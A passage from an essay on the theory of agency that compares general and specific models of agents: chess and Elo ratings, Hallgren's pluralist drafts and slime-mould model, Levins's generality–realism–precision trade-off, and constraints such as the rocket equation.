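A general theory might also be too much to ask for. MacDermott made his chess comparison in reply to a 2022 paper by Issa Rice and David Manheim on arguments for research into highly reliable agent designs. By his account, they treat predicting agents in general as asking for much more than building an agent.

The "confused" post gives a reason to believe this, which is that a builder can choose an easy case but a forecaster has to handle whatever comes along. Programmers, for example, can write programs that they can prove correct, but they cannot verify an arbitrary program. Anyone can see that a program that counts to ten will stop, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

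The author concludes that AI safety researchers should work on specific problems, such as how one system can reliably allow another to correct it, rather than on agency in general. One commenter doubted that the builder's advantage lasts, because a mind that can change itself may discard the parts its designers understood. The designers therefore need to know which parts of a mind tend to survive such changes, which is a question about minds in general.

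MacDermott replied that the two tasks need different kinds of understanding, and we can take his chess comparison further. A perfect chess program has a short description: follow every possible continuation to the end of the game and pick the best move. No computer could finish running it, and the programmer would learn nothing about how a beginner plays from writing it. Elo ratings, by contrast, predict results between people and between programs from one number per player. Someone who doesn't know how the pieces move could use the Elo formula to calculate that a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points.

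The Elo formula is a successful generic model of chess players, but it does not predict their moves. So Rice and Manheim are right if a theory has to give guarantees about every agent, and MacDermott is right if it only has to describe rough regularities. *Meta-theory of rationality*, the series that includes the post about confusion, asks how closely we should expect theories for building agents to be connected with theories for describing them, and in chess, at least, the connection is loose.

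### Several models of one colony

Some researchers would rather study the variety of models than remove it. For example, an economist can model a foraging colony of harvester ants as a market in which a strong scent trail acts like a high price and attracts more workers. A biologist can model the colony as a single organism with ants as its cells, and a cognitive scientist can model it as a system that processes information and stores memories in its trails. In his research programme, Jonas Hallgren treats these models as tools that each field developed for its own predictions. He hopes to draw up a "phylogeny", or family tree, of such models, which might show which of them share mathematical ancestors and can be combined.

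The example doesn't clearly show that we need both models. If someone wipes away a trail, both researchers expect the workers to scatter, the economist because the price has vanished and the cognitive scientist because the colony has forgotten. They make the same prediction in different terms. Pluralism about models becomes interesting only when the models disagree, or when one covers something the others leave out.

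In the early draft *A Natural History of Agency*, Hallgren (2025) calls the fields' models complementary descriptions of different scales. But Hallgren also assumes that every agent, at every scale, minimises free energy, which makes the theory a unified one despite the pluralist history that accompanies it. The argument is that selection favours fitness, that fitness amounts to accurate prediction, and that accurate prediction amounts to low free energy. The second step is doubtful because the most accurate predictor isn't always the most likely to survive. If one rustle in a hundred is a fox, a rabbit that acts as if there is never a fox will be right 99% of the time, but it is likely to be eaten sooner than one that runs from every rustle. A defender could include survival in what the rabbit expects, but free energy would then no longer measure accuracy alone.

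The next draft, *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026), replaces these assumptions with a survey of six fields. It lists which features each field treats as necessary (N) or sufficient (S) for its models. "Theory of mind" here means the ability to represent what others believe and want.

| Field | Goals | Limited computation | Memory | Strategic reasoning | Theory of mind |
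|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural economics | N | N | N | N | S |
| Evolutionary biology | N | N | S | S | – |
| Developmental biology | N | N | N | S | S |
| AI and robotics | N | N | N | N | S |
| Control theory | N | N | S | S | – |
| Cognitive science | N | N | N | N | N |

The first two columns look like a common core, but one with little content. Hallgren chose fields that study goal-directed systems, which nearly guaranteed the result in the first column. The second column doesn't distinguish agents from other physical systems, since all of them have limited computation.

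Hallgren's S labels, for "sufficient", are also unreliable. He defines a sufficient feature as one that guarantees all the others a model needs. But he gives strategic reasoning an S in evolutionary biology while noting that simple reactive rules often suffice, which means biologists can usually do without strategic reasoning. His attempt to derive some features from others has a similar problem. He claims that memory, which he defines as keeping an internal state over time, implies having a goal, but a notebook has memory in this sense without having a goal.

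Hallgren's most detailed case is a slime mould that finds the shortest route through a maze. A control theorist, he suggests, would model the amount of slime $\rho_i$ in each tube as

$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt} = \alpha(\rho_i^* - \rho_i) + \beta\sum_j (\rho_j - \rho_i)$$

where $\rho_i^*$ is a target that depends on nearby food and $j$ runs over the neighbouring tubes. A developmental biologist would describe regions of the cell that sense and respond to local conditions, a computer scientist would describe a search algorithm, and a cognitive scientist would probably deny that the slime mould is an agent.

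The control equation does not in general predict rapid convergence on the best path, although Hallgren claims it does. If two neighbouring tubes have targets of 10 and 4, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the amounts settle at 8 and 6. The exchange between the tubes makes them more alike, whereas a slime mould in a maze strengthens one route and withdraws from the rest. Hallgren also writes that tests support different models in different contexts, but he describes no experiment that compares the four models. Such an experiment would be easy to design. The control model allows no learning between trials, so an experimenter could test it by running the same slime mould through the same maze twice.

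Both drafts are unfinished, with many blank citations, so it would be unfair to judge the whole programme by them. But readers of a simpler version of the table raised objections that would still apply to finished drafts. One pointed out that a tick under "memory" hides the interesting differences. Memory is a state variable in control theory, may be the genome in biology, and divides into memories of events, facts and skills in cognitive science. This reader wanted a guide for translating between the fields' mathematics, and warned that asking experts to correct a finished description would anchor them to it. Another reader thought the intentional stance only postpones the main question. If we call something an agent because the description helps us predict it, we still need to know why the description helps with some things and not others.

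### Generality, realism and precision

Ecologists had a similar dispute decades earlier. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), Richard Levins argued that no manageable model can be as general, realistic and precise as its maker would like. A model that included everything relevant would have too many parameters to measure and equations that nobody could solve, and nobody could interpret a solution even if there were one. Modellers therefore have to give something up. Fisheries scientists gave up generality and modelled particular stocks in detail. Others gave up realism and wrote simple, exact equations for predators and prey. Levins preferred to give up precision and look for qualitative results that hold under many different assumptions.

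Models of agents divide in much the same way. The programs that Kasenberg and colleagues found for rats are precise and fairly realistic, but they fit particular experiments. Expected utility theory is general and precise but leaves out most of what happens in a mind. The rule that animals stay longer in a patch when the next one is further away holds for dozens of species but doesn't predict how long a bird will stay. Centaur seems to escape Levins's first two difficulties, because computers can now fit a hundred million parameters, but it still faces the third.

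Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober published the best-known criticism in 1993. They argued that the three properties need not conflict, because adding a relevant variable can make a model more realistic and more widely applicable without making its predictions vaguer. The foraging bird shows what they had in mind. Suppose that a patch yields $30t/(t+h)$ insects in $t$ minutes, where $h$ is the time that the bird needs to find half of them. With a travel time of $\tau$, the best time to leave is

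$$t^* = \sqrt{h\tau}$$

In the earlier example $h$ was 1 minute, so a bird that traveled for 4 minutes should stay for 2 minutes. If $h$ is 4 minutes, the bird should stay for 4 minutes. If $h$ can vary, the model covers many more patches, and every prediction is as exact as before.

Orzack and Sober are right that logic does not force the trade-off. But the observer now has to measure $h$ in each habitat, and without that measurement can predict only that longer journeys mean longer stays. Levins's claim therefore still holds in a practical form. The more agents a model covers, the more someone has to find out about each agent before the model makes exact predictions. The same is true of every generic model with refitted parameters.

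### Between one theory and many

Agents might share a core to which each kind adds something of its own. This is one position between a single complete theory and an unrelated model for every creature. The core might be a preference over outcomes and a cost of processing information, with additions such as the monkeys' separate attraction to novelty. The claim is empty if the additions explain all the behavior, so its supporters should show that knowing the core lets them model a new agent with less data. Aguiar and Kashaev's forecasting model, which improved after training on artificial consistent purchases, is an example of needing less data, but only for human consumers.

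Another possibility is a family of different models with rules for choosing among them. Hallgren offers two plausible rules. A model needs memory when an agent's present observations do not reveal everything relevant about its situation, and it needs strategic reasoning when the results of the agent's actions depend on other agents' choices. These rules refer to the agent's circumstances, so a researcher can apply them before seeing how well any model fits. If researchers instead picked the best-fitting model afterwards, a large enough family could fit almost anything. A third rule might depend on whether individuals compare the options themselves. In studies of house-hunting ants, the tug-of-war model suited single ants, which compare nests themselves, and the race model suited colonies, whose scouts mostly do not. If that difference also predicted which model fits other animals and groups,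 the family would be more than a list of models.

The most modest position is that there are general constraints on agents but no general predictions. A commenter on the "confused" post compared the present state of AI safety research with the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903. According to the equation, a single-stage rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second must start with about 20 times its final mass to gain 9 kilometres per second. The equation applies to every such rocket but cannot be used to predict where any of them is going. Some results about agents are similar. If food is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a junction, a rat with no clue to its location will find it on the first try half the time at best, and so will a robot. An observer who knows this can rule out a better score for both of them, but cannot predict which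 way either will turn.
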